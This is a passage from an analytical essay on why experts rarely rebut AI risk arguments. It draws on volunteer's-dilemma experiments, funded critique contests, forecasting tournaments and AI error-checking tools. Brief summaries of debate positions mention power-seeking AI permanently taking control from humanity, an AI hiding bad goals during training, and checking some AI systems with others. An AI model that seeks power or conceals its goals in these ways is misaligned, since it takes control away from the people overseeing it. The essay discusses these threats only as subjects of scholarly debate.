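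Goeree and colleagues explain this by randomness in people's choices, together with lasting differences in how willing they are to volunteer. In a big group, a little randomness can make it much more likely that someone volunteers. If volunteering costs half the benefit, perfectly rational players in a group of 100 each volunteer less than 1% of the time, and nobody volunteers in about half of groups. If confusion or generosity raises each person's chance of volunteering to just 3%, the share of groups without a volunteer drops to 5%.

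Kopányi-Peuker tried much larger groups. In the experiment, 648 students in Amsterdam and Valencia played the game once. Everyone in a group got €10 if at least one member volunteered, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8. The table gives the share who volunteered.

| Group size | Volunteering cost €5 | Volunteering cost €8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 20% |
| 15 | 20% | 11% |
| 39 | 23% | 23% |
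| About 100 | 21% | 18% |

Volunteering did not fall further in groups larger than 15. Many groups of three had no volunteer, but every group of 15 or more had at least one. In the group of 103 people who faced the €5 cost, about 22 volunteered, although the theory predicts fewer than one. However, there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost. Luck also played a part in the smaller groups. If each person volunteers 11% of the time, a group of 15 should have no volunteer about one time in six.

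The students who didn't volunteer mostly said that they had expected others to do it. They were free-riding, then, but enough people volunteered anyway.

The same thing happened when helpers got no money back. In the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues described earlier, the share of people who refused to give up $4 anonymously rose from 40% with one possible helper to 55% with seven. If those seven decide independently, the chance that they all refuse is under 2%. Bergstrom and colleagues also tried announcing the helper's name to the room. When helping cost $1, this raised the share of people eager to do the job themselves from 22% to 36%. When it cost $4, the share rose only from 15% to 19%. If that pattern holds for more demanding work, a little public credit won't produce many rebuttals.

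### Waiting for someone else to move

An expert can put off writing a rebuttal, so experiments in which people choose *when* to act are a closer match. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports an experiment in which a victim lost money until somebody paid to stop the loss. Most people helped immediately if they were the only bystander. With two bystanders, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer. Victims with more bystanders still got help sooner and more often. About 30% of people never helped, so a victim with only one bystander often got no help, but the chance that four bystanders would all be people who never help is below 1%.

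Campos-Mercade argues that the delay is a sign of free-riding rather than diffusion of responsibility. People who feel less responsible in a group would help less often but would have no reason to help later, whereas people who hope someone else will help have a reason to wait. This distinction may be too neat, because Darley and Latané's students were also slower in larger groups, and they seemed torn about what to do, with no sign that they were calculating. Still, the distinction means that a drop in helping is not necessarily evidence of a weaker sense of duty.

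People can also wait for each other until it is too late. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to produce a volunteer. About 16% of the groups never did, and two-thirds of the others did so only at the last moment. Experts who could write a rebuttal have no deadline to prompt them.

### Teams of three hundred

For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people through an online job site to do real work. Each person spent about 15 minutes rating 30 comments from an internet forum, partly for hate speech. Afterwards, the researchers asked for one volunteer per team to rate 30 more. If anybody in the team agreed, every member would receive €0.90. The teams had 3, 30 or 300 members. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered,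 with no reliable difference between team sizes, which means that about 160 people in a team of 300 would volunteer for a job that needed one.

The workers had noticed the size of their team, since 93% remembered it correctly. They also disliked the extra work. Only 27% agreed to do it when there was no bonus, compared with 68% when a worker's bonus depended only on his or her own decision. Free-riding probably explains the difference between that 68% and the teams' average of 53%, but it was no worse in teams of 300 than in teams of three.

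One possible reason is that the work had a purpose, since researchers were going to use the ratings. In a further experiment with 338 people, Hillenbrand and colleagues told some of them that nobody would use the extra ratings. Of these people, 72% volunteered in teams of 3 and 55% in teams of 30. Among people who believed the work was useful, the figures were 73% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. Hillenbrand and colleagues think people pay less attention to what others might do when the job itself seems worthwhile. If so, group size could matter more for doubters, who may see little point in a rebuttal, than for people who worry about AI.

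The evidence for this is weak, though. Volunteering was lower in the larger teams whether or not the work had a purpose, and 338 participants are too few to reliably distinguish a 17-point drop from a 9-point drop.

For every 10 percentage points of extra confidence that somebody else would volunteer, workers were about 5 points more likely to volunteer themselves. The theory predicts the opposite, because someone who is sure that a teammate will volunteer can collect €0.90 for doing nothing. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people follow what they believe their colleagues are doing because they don't want to seem selfish, even to themselves. It may also be that people who had decided to volunteer assumed that others were like them. The experiment didn't change anyone's expectations, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

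If experts are like these workers, those who see that nobody in their department answers AI risk arguments would conclude that answering them isn't part of the job, whereas a free-rider would realise that waiting for others to reply had failed. Silence could then last for years without anyone hoping to benefit from somebody else's work, and a few serious replies might be enough to prompt more.

### How a rebuttal differs from these tasks

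In the cash games and the online job, volunteers ended up better off than if nobody had volunteered. Even Kopányi-Peuker's students who paid €8 kept €2 that they would otherwise have lost. An expert who spends weeks writing a careful rebuttal may well end up worse off than if nobody had written one, and then the number of other experts makes no difference. People in some of the other experiments did accept a loss to help a stranger, but only of a few dollars or euros.

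None of these tasks required expertise either. Darley and Latané pointed out that anybody can report an emergency, while rescuing a swimmer takes skill. When they told students that the other listener was preparing for medical school and sometimes worked in an emergency ward, the students went for help just as readily. People are more inclined to defer when the task is difficult. In *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*, 33.5% of respondents said they would use a defibrillator if no staff were around, compared with 27.4% if they saw station staff or security guards. About 74% said they would call for help in either case.

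This was a survey of intentions and the drop was modest, but experts on AI have similar opportunities to defer. Machine learning researchers can leave the orthogonality thesis to philosophers, who can leave the speed of AI progress to them. Few people may therefore be able to write the whole rebuttal. If there were only five, each with a 5% chance of writing it, the chance that nobody did would be 77%. The cause would then be a shortage of qualified authors, and a larger field would help if it contained more of them.

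Experts also have information that the participants lacked. Darley and Latané's students couldn't tell whether somebody had already gone for help, and Hillenbrand and colleagues didn't tell workers whether a teammate had already done the job. An expert can check whether a rebuttal exists before starting one, and after several years without a good answer, it is hard to keep assuming that somebody must be working on one.

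Bystanders may also fail to act because of what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which each sees the others doing nothing and concludes that nothing is wrong. An expert might likewise take colleagues' silence to mean that the arguments don't deserve a reply, much as Karnofsky once took experts' silence to mean that they had strong reasons not to worry. In Campos-Mercade's waiting experiment, everyone knew exactly how much the victim was losing, so nobody could make this mistake, and the results don't show how common it is among experts.

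### How much diffusion would silence require?

Diffusion of responsibility would have to be very strong to keep everyone in a large field from writing a rebuttal. In Darley and Latané's experiment, the presence of four others cut a person's chance of helping in time from 85% to 31%, or by a factor of almost three. Suppose an expert who felt solely responsible would have a 10% chance of writing a rebuttal, and belonging to a field of 1,000 also divided this by three. If the experts decided independently, the chance that none of them wrote one would be less than one in a trillion. For there to be an even chance of no rebuttal, each expert's chance would have to fall to about 0.07%, which means dividing it by more than 140. None of these experiments found a drop nearly that large, and volunteering had stopped falling in the biggest groups.

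Experts' decisions are not fully independent, because they read the same journals and care about the same colleagues' opinions. If they all find the subject embarrassing, a thousand of them may be as silent as ten. But embarrassment would then explain the silence, and it would keep an expert quiet even if there were nobody to share the responsibility with.

Diffusion of responsibility also requires a sense of duty. Many of the students who failed to report the seizure had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. A researcher who is bored by AI risk is in a very different state of mind. Diffusion may well explain why a particular expert who wanted the arguments answered never wrote an answer, or why an answer came late. It can explain a whole field's silence only if most of its members would have been very unlikely to write even if they had thought the job was theirs alone.

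## What happened when rebuttals were paid for or became cheaper

Funders have several times asked particular people to criticise an AI risk argument, or offered money to anyone who could. A good paid rebuttal is evidence against the explanation that doubters had no answer. It doesn't show whether they had been leaving the work to one another, lacked academic credit for it, or weren't interested, because payment would help in all three cases. If no paid rebuttal is judged good, the result is harder to interpret, because the money may have been too little or attracted the wrong people, or the judges may not have wanted to change their minds.

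### Reviews of an argument in six steps

In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher working for Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report that divided the AI risk argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps were true. These multiply to about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The report gave critics the standard argument that many had complained of lacking, and a reviewer only had to say which of the six numbers was wrong and why.

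Open Philanthropy asked for reviews, and Carlsmith collected them in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Twelve reviewers let him publish their comments, and an academic economist declined. Six of the twelve, including Garfinkel, worked in or close to AI safety or effective altruism. Four were academic philosophers, and the other two, both anonymous, were a computer scientist and a software engineer. Their estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares). Seven were below Carlsmith's 5% and five were above it.

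Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, to assess the same steps. They first worked alone, and then a larger group discussed and revised the forecasts. Carlsmith (2023) reported the combined figures in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares them with his own figures and those of two reviewers, Thorstad and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

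| Step | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look useful | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
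| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the last three. They thought people would probably build dangerous systems but stop them before they took over. Thorstad's tiny figure comes mostly from two steps. He wanted more argument in favor of the claim that capable systems would seek power as a means to other goals, and he doubted that humanity would lose control permanently.

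Other reviewers had different objections. David Wallace, a philosopher, suspected that anyone who learned how to build such systems would also learn a good deal about how to give them goals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who put the overall risk at 0.5%, thought people could correct a misbehaving system fairly easily with help from other AI systems, unless one system suddenly became much more capable than the others.

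These reviews come close to careful rebuttals, so at least some doubters could write one when asked. The philosophers did so even though a review posted online does very little for an academic career. This fits the earlier suggestion that asking one expert by name may be enough. But most of the reviewers disputed the size of the danger without dismissing it, and eight of the twelve put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or higher. Several already had links to effective altruism, so their reviews don't show what a sceptical outsider would have written.

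Dividing the argument into steps also produced lower estimates than the same people gave for the risk overall. Garfinkel's figures implied a risk of 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed about 2%. The superforecasters' figures for the separate steps multiply to about 0.2%, although they put the overall risk at 1%. People may be too reluctant to give any step a very high probability, or may forget that the later steps are more likely if the early ones have come true. A critic who relies on a long series of ifs, as Shermer did, could make almost any danger look small by adding more.

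Some of the detailed discussion remained unresolved. Garfinkel wanted a clearer account of what it means for an AI system to plan. He gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The full version simulates possible continuations before it moves, and can improve its choice given more time. Without the simulations, a trained network picks a move immediately, which Garfinkel didn't think was planning in the same sense. Kokotajlo replied that a large enough network might learn to run something like those simulations internally. Garfinkel granted that this was conceivable, but only for a network with a huge number of layers. He felt that he and Carlsmith still hadn't understood each other.

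The superforecasters' written arguments didn't change Carlsmith's mind much either. He lowered his confidence a little, mainly because people with good forecasting records had given lower estimates. He suggested that a forecaster's skill may lie in judging how much weight to give each consideration, and that such judgments are hard to argue about. If that is right, a sceptic could be correct about the risk and still be unable to write a persuasive rebuttal, even if paid to.

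### Half a million dollars for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its views about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the prizes, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control of AI at 15%, if somebody developed AI by 2070 that could do any human job. Anyone who published an analysis that moved this estimate to 7% or 35% would get $500,000. The fund offered the same sum for large changes in its estimates of when such AI would arrive.

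Beckstead mentioned a common complaint that speculation about AI was full of mistakes that experts could easily explain but "can't be bothered to seriously engage with". The prizes were partly meant to test whether this was true. At $200 an hour, $500,000 would pay for 2,500 hours of work, or a dozen careful rebuttals of 200 hours each.

But a prize pays only the winner. Someone who spends 200 hours on an entry gives up time worth $40,000, so trying for the $500,000 makes financial sense only if the chance of winning is above 8%. A sceptic had reasons to think it was lower. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars to address a danger would admit a mistake. He also thought that the reviews of Carlsmith's report, though helpful to varying degrees, would not have won large prizes.

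To reassure sceptics, the fund promised that a jury of superforecasters would independently read some of the best-received entries and look for any that the fund had wrongly passed over. One reader of the announcement suggested adding well-known doubters to the judges, such as Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Another proposed spending part of the budget on finding people likely to have good objections and approaching them personally, as Open Philanthropy had done with Carlsmith's reviewers.

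A third commenter worried that the fund would read too much into an unclaimed prize. Critics didn't know exactly why the fund held its views, so they might attack arguments that it didn't rely on. The fund might then conclude that nobody had found a flaw despite a $1.5 million bounty, and that "this is pretty strong evidence we are correct!" The commenter asked the fund to reply to critics so that they could find out what it actually thought. This was a sensible request, because the prize could go unclaimed either because the fund was right or because critics had guessed wrongly about its reasons.

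The prize did attract some sceptical writing. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argued that AI would change the world but wouldn't take it over through superior strategy. Barak, a Harvard professor, was the sort of expert the fund presumably hoped to reach, though he and Edelman might have written the essay anyway. The page also lists Katja Grace's counterarguments and several posts that argued for *more* concern.

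In November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that it was now very unlikely that anyone would receive the prizes. Nobody judged the entries, so the most expensive test of whether experts "can't be bothered" ended without a result. FTX money had also paid for a separate contest that year, which offered $100,000 for criticism of effective altruism in general (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022, *Announcing a contest*).

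### Six winners and an unconvinced panel

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller replacement in 2023. Under its published rules, it offered a total of $225,000 for six essays on when human-level AI would arrive or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The judges were anonymous members of its staff, whose estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Two-thirds of an entry's score depended on whether it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how much it clarified the ideas.

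Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries. The six winners mostly argued for less concern, or for a later arrival of powerful AI:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize of $50,000 for arguing that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. People who expected to be dead or much richer soon would save less, and that would push interest rates up.
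- Quintin Pope won the other first prize for an essay against the idea, which some believers draw from human evolution, that an AI's abilities could suddenly outgrow its good behaviour.
- David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff each won $37,500. Wheaton put the chance that an AI would by default hide bad goals during training below 1%, and Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of a takeover by comparing it with other kinds of events.
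- Michael Cohen and Alex Bates each won $25,000. Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Bates that common ways of estimating AI risk ignore how uncertain their inputs are.

Several of these essays deal with a single step of the argument, as a careful rebuttal must, which counts against the strong form of the inability explanation. However, the contest did not prompt all of them. Bates's essay was online in October 2022, within a month of the Future Fund's announcement and five months before Open Philanthropy launched its contest. The rules allowed such entries because Open Philanthropy hoped to rescue work begun for the cancelled prize.

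The money was also modest. If the entrants had shared the $225,000 equally, each would have received about $1,670, or a little over eight hours' pay at $200 an hour. Only one entry in 22 won anything. At that rate, someone who spent 200 hours on an essay would have needed an 80% chance of a first prize to break even. The judges also expected entries over 5,000 words to be harder to engage with. The contest therefore suited people who already had an argument or would have enjoyed writing one for little or no pay, and it was a weak test of whether money could persuade an uninterested expert to start from nothing.

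Nobody published a breakdown of who entered. Before the deadline, the organisers expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic outlook. They encouraged entrants to post their essays on the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong, where the audience was already interested in AI risk. The EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* listing includes "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" and "The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?", so both sides took part.

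When a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy was now less worried, one of the organisers replied that the essays together had not moved the judges' views "a ton". They added that a contest for the best challenges to the staff's views would naturally have winners more sceptical than the staff. Schukraft had already warned that the judges didn't endorse every argument, and that they sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected.

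That remark is more informative than the prizes. Open Philanthropy had promised to choose six winners, whereas the Future Fund would have kept its $500,000 if nobody moved its estimates far enough. The awards show that the judges found six essays useful, but the organiser's reply suggests that none would have halved the judges' estimate of the risk. A believer might conclude that even the best of the paid critics had no adequate answer, while a sceptic might conclude that the judges were too attached to their beliefs.

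Open Philanthropy was a reasonable judge of whether an essay had taught its staff something. The rules required blind grading in the first round, and the panel included both global health and AI staff. But one critic pointed out that a foundation would normally fill most of the seats on a scientific prize panel with outside experts. The organisers had decided against outside judges because they wanted to learn what would change their own minds. They also admitted that they might fail to recognise an excellent point in an unfamiliar style.

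The judges' reasoning would have been more useful to people outside Open Philanthropy than their choice of winners. One reader complained that nobody could tell which points had impressed the judges and which they had rejected, so most of the effort on both sides would be wasted. The same reader had earlier offered a rebuttal to the essay on interest rates and couldn't understand why that essay had won. An explanation of where each winning argument succeeded or failed would have helped other readers too, but writing one is also a public good, and the contest paid nobody to do it.

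### Sceptics who spent 80 hours on the subject

Schukraft announced a separate $75,000 award for what Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views. It went to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022. Participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write persuasive arguments, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

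The two groups remained far apart. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants hadn't seen the risk arguments before and had too little time to absorb them among a dozen other subjects. One participant commented on Carlsmith's post that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their own subgroup. Many participants may not have debated the arguments at length, so the tournament didn't show that a long debate would fail to persuade people.

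The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with a $150,000 grant from Open Philanthropy. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for events that might change their minds.

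The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Eighty hours is less than the 200 in the earlier examples but much more than a columnist spends on a dismissal. If doubters were sceptical only because they didn't know the arguments, the project should have revealed that.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
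|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small fall in the worried participants' estimates had little to do with the sceptics. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

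Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. The two sides also agreed about more than their estimates suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried participants gave 40%. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

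The sceptics and the worried participants also disagreed about what counts as a good reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that an argument with many steps could predict the future. The worried participants trusted such arguments more, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species had often been fatal to others. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one commenter suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, which takes several steps. Another agreed, but replied that an argument is probably too weak to rely on if it doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records.

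The collaboration shows that doubters will study the arguments at length when somebody organises and funds the work, which counts against the view that they have nothing to say. But neither side convinced the other, so the result is no more evidence for the risk arguments than against them. The project was also meant to find events that would change people's minds, and nobody had to write a public rebuttal.

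Projects like this fairly often end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and the rest said it was complicated. Such work can at least earn academic credit. The AI project was published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

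By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and AI had advanced faster than either the superforecasters or the experts expected. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%.

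This weakens the sceptics' assumption that change will be slow, at least for AI. It doesn't show they were wrong about extinction, since someone can expect rapid progress and still think people will keep control. Across all the resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between accuracy and views on long-term risks.

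### Paying people to find errors in science

Scientists have tried paying critics by the job. The usual way of finding mistakes depends heavily on luck. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes how a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce an influential economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff for a class assignment. He discovered that they had left five of 20 countries out of a key calculation. By then the paper was three years old. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the errors but maintained that their overall conclusion was sound.

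In February 2024 the psychologist Malte Elson and colleagues launched ERROR, a programme modelled on the "bug bounties" that technology companies pay to people who report software faults. Elson, Hussey and colleagues complain in *ERЯOR* that science rarely rewards people for finding errors. Horizons (2024) put the programme's starting budget at 250,000 Swiss francs. In an article quoted in Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers*, Elson wrote that reviewers would receive up to 1,000 francs per paper checked, plus a bonus for any errors they found. More severe errors earn larger payments, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* project page.

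The base payment removes most of the risk of unpaid work that entrants faced in the AI contests. A reviewer who checks a paper and finds nothing still gets paid, so people don't need to be confident of success before they start. The payment also makes a review that finds no errors more informative than an unclaimed prize, because readers know that a qualified person checked the paper, whereas the best critics may never have entered a prize contest.

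ERROR also pays authors who cooperate. According to Horizons, a researcher who submits a paper for checking gets 250 francs. Reviewers often need an author's data and code, and people who have agreed to a review are less likely to treat it as an attack. Carlsmith's reviewers had a similar advantage, because he published their comments together with his replies.

Even with money, the process wasn't quick. The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific errors* reported in October 2024 that the programme had posted its first review, at most about eight months after launching.

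It is also easier to agree that a spreadsheet leaves out a country than that a step in an AI risk argument is doubtful. Reinhart and Rogoff could dispute how much the mistake mattered, but not that they had made it. If Thorstad applied for a bounty for arguing that a step in Carlsmith's report was far too pessimistic, and Kokotajlo applied for one for arguing that the same step was too optimistic, the funder would have to decide who was right before paying either.

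### AI systems as cheap critics

AI can now do much of this checking. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5 that looked for objective mistakes in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. It found an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025, and could propose correct fixes for about 76% of the mistakes. Researchers submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers before GPT-5 came out, so the increase doesn't mean that they ignored the new tool.

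Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. They caught different errors, so a critic can catch many more by using several. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal to anyone who checks each complaint by hand.

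All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Missing omissions could be a serious weakness in a critic of AI risk arguments, because much of the difficulty in a long informal argument comes from what the author left out, such as an unstated assumption or a scenario in which people notice the problem and fix it. But seven errors in psychology papers are too few to show how AI would perform on a philosophical argument, and systems improve quickly.

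In the earlier example, a rebuttal took 200 hours to write and was worth 2 hours of work to its author. If AI cut the work to 20 hours, a self-interested expert would still lose by writing it. Even at 1 hour, the experts would be back in a volunteer's dilemma, with about a 50% chance in a large group that nobody writes. An expert with almost no interest in the subject, for whom a rebuttal was worth only 6 minutes, still wouldn't write one. As the work shrinks, the first people to respond should be those who nearly wrote something before, such as a doubter who had worked out an objection but never found the time to answer the likely replies.

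As of December 2026, there is little evidence that people have published more criticism because AI has made it easier to write. *To Err Is Human* and Litvak's benchmark measure how well AI finds mistakes, not how many critiques people then publish. A count would also be hard to interpret, because AI risk has become a much more prominent subject over the same period. Even an increase caused by AI wouldn't show whether rebuttals had been scarce because of free-riding or because critics couldn't find the objections. AI reduces the effort of writing a rebuttal, but it may also find objections that no human critic had thought of.

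Making critiques easier to draft doesn't remove the other obstacles. Journals that limit critiques to 1,000 words don't allow more for those written with AI, and most researchers still won't see a critique after it is published. Hundreds of mediocre critiques could also make the best one harder to find. Somebody has to check an AI-written critique before others can rely on it, and that check is also a public good.

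Some of the new criticism may never be public. A student choosing a career can ask an AI system where Carlsmith's argument is weakest and get a long answer within minutes. The student no longer has to wait for an expert to volunteer a critique, but nobody else can learn from the answer or correct it.

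## Who wrote rebuttals anyway, and what they stood to gain

Some people have written long criticisms of AI risk arguments that nobody commissioned, with little or no chance of a prize. They could have left the work to somebody else, so their reasons for doing it may show why others didn't.

### A list of gaps from inside the field

Katja Grace published her counterarguments on 31 August 2022 on the website of AI Impacts, the research group she founded. Since 2009, she had belonged to the community that worries about AI. She put the chance of doom from AI at about 7% in an interview a few months later with van der Merwe and Stafforini, who write a newsletter on existential risk.

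Grace divided the basic case into three claims: that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be disastrous for people, and that such systems will then take control of the future. She saw gaps in all three. For example, a system could tidy a house by following a huge number of fixed reactions, without ever looking for strange new ways to keep it tidy. Systems that pursue a goal relentlessly would also tend to do less serious things their owners dislike, so customers might prefer less relentless ones.

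Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because an AI that learned all of them except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one endlessly repeated moment. Grace thought AI was unlikely to make that kind of mistake. An AI system trained on photographs almost never leaves the nose off a face, as a child drawing from memory may do. If AI learned values as well as it learns faces, its errors might be small enough to tolerate.

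Grace's broadest objection was that the same argument would also imply that corporations threaten humanity's survival. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do things no individual can, and seek power, yet few people expect them to wipe us out. A believer might answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, but then the argument has to mention that difference. Grace told van der Merwe and Stafforini that the comparison shows only that the case is incomplete, not that AI is safe, because AI systems might be much more powerful than any corporation.

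The post took Grace less preparation than it would have taken an outsider. She based her outline of the case on "countless conversations" and reading, and put off reviewing other people's arguments. She was also testing material for pages that AI Impacts planned to publish, so the work was part of her job. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, lists the post under the Future Fund's prize, but the money probably didn't prompt it, because she published it before the fund announced the prize in September.

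Believers answered her within about four months. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied that other writers had already filled most of the gaps, or that the gaps disappeared in a slightly different version of the argument. In their version, it doesn't matter whether a system is relentless. A system that can reliably do something all of humanity can't must find new ways of doing it, and many of those will involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. A commenter objected that people would meanwhile get better at controlling AI, partly by using some systems to check others, so the ability needed for a takeover would keep rising. One of the pair agreed that their reply hadn't dealt with this well.

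Grace was confused that nobody in a community that loves explicit reasoning had carefully written out the case *for* the risk much earlier. She cited Carlsmith's report as a recent exception. If believers took that long to state their own argument, the critics' delay in answering it looks less suspicious.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, whose essay is also on the prize page, had less history in the debate. In van der Merwe and Stafforini's summary, Barak and Edelman argue that the real contest would be between people assisted by AI systems with short-term goals and AI systems with long-term goals. AI should have a much bigger advantage over people in short-term planning than in long-term planning, so the people with AI assistants might well keep control. This objection to a particular step in the argument for AI risk led Barak and Edelman to propose favouring the development of systems that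 plan over short periods.

### A philosopher who wanted something published to answer

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputed the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. The dispute depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to make.

Suppose each doubling of intelligence takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also lets the systems do research twice as fast. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, any number of further doublings will fit into the following three years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down. Thorstad argued that believers had not produced enough evidence for accelerating growth.

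In a blog post about the paper, Thorstad wrote that if each doubling is harder than the last, the pace must slow. A reader pointed out that this doesn't follow, as the first example shows. The paper itself avoids the mistake. Its summary also became more modest between versions. The working paper of November 2022 called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the journal version calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend because a critic only has to show that believers haven't made their case.

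In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025, Thorstad explained his reasons for writing. He came to the subject by taking a research job at the Global Priorities Institute in 2020. People kept asking him to respond to forum posts, blog posts and Discord chats, which he thought fell below the standard academics expect before they reply. He chose the singularity hypothesis because Chalmers and Bostrom had both defended it in print. He thought it was already becoming less popular, but in 2021 it was the only extreme AI risk argument with enough support for him to answer.

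He also disliked most of the existing replies. Some critics thought they could refute the hypothesis by pointing out that nobody can define intelligence. Thorstad agreed with Chalmers that this fails, because a believer can replace intelligence with scores on a hundred different reasoning tests and make the same prediction. A free-rider would have been content to point to the existing rebuttals, but they gave Thorstad a reason to write a better one.

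He got academic credit for the paper, and he also got money from the side he was criticising. Effective altruists paid for most of his Oxford job, and at the time of the interview he had a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Silicon Valley. He thinks philanthropists should spend less on existential risk, which would leave less money for work like his. His funding therefore gave him a reason to study the subject but no obvious reason to criticise it.

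Thorstad said that readers tended to react in one of two ways. Some agreed that the hypothesis was weak and moved on to other reasons for worrying about AI. Others said they had never claimed that growth would accelerate, only that AI would reach human level and keep improving. He considered the second reaction a retreat to an entirely different claim.

A full reply took until July 2025, two years and eight months after the working paper. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author answered recent philosophical criticisms of the hypothesis. They distinguished a strong version from a weak one, and argued that the weak one is nearly as worrying and much easier to defend. They also presented evidence and a mathematical model in favour of rapid growth.

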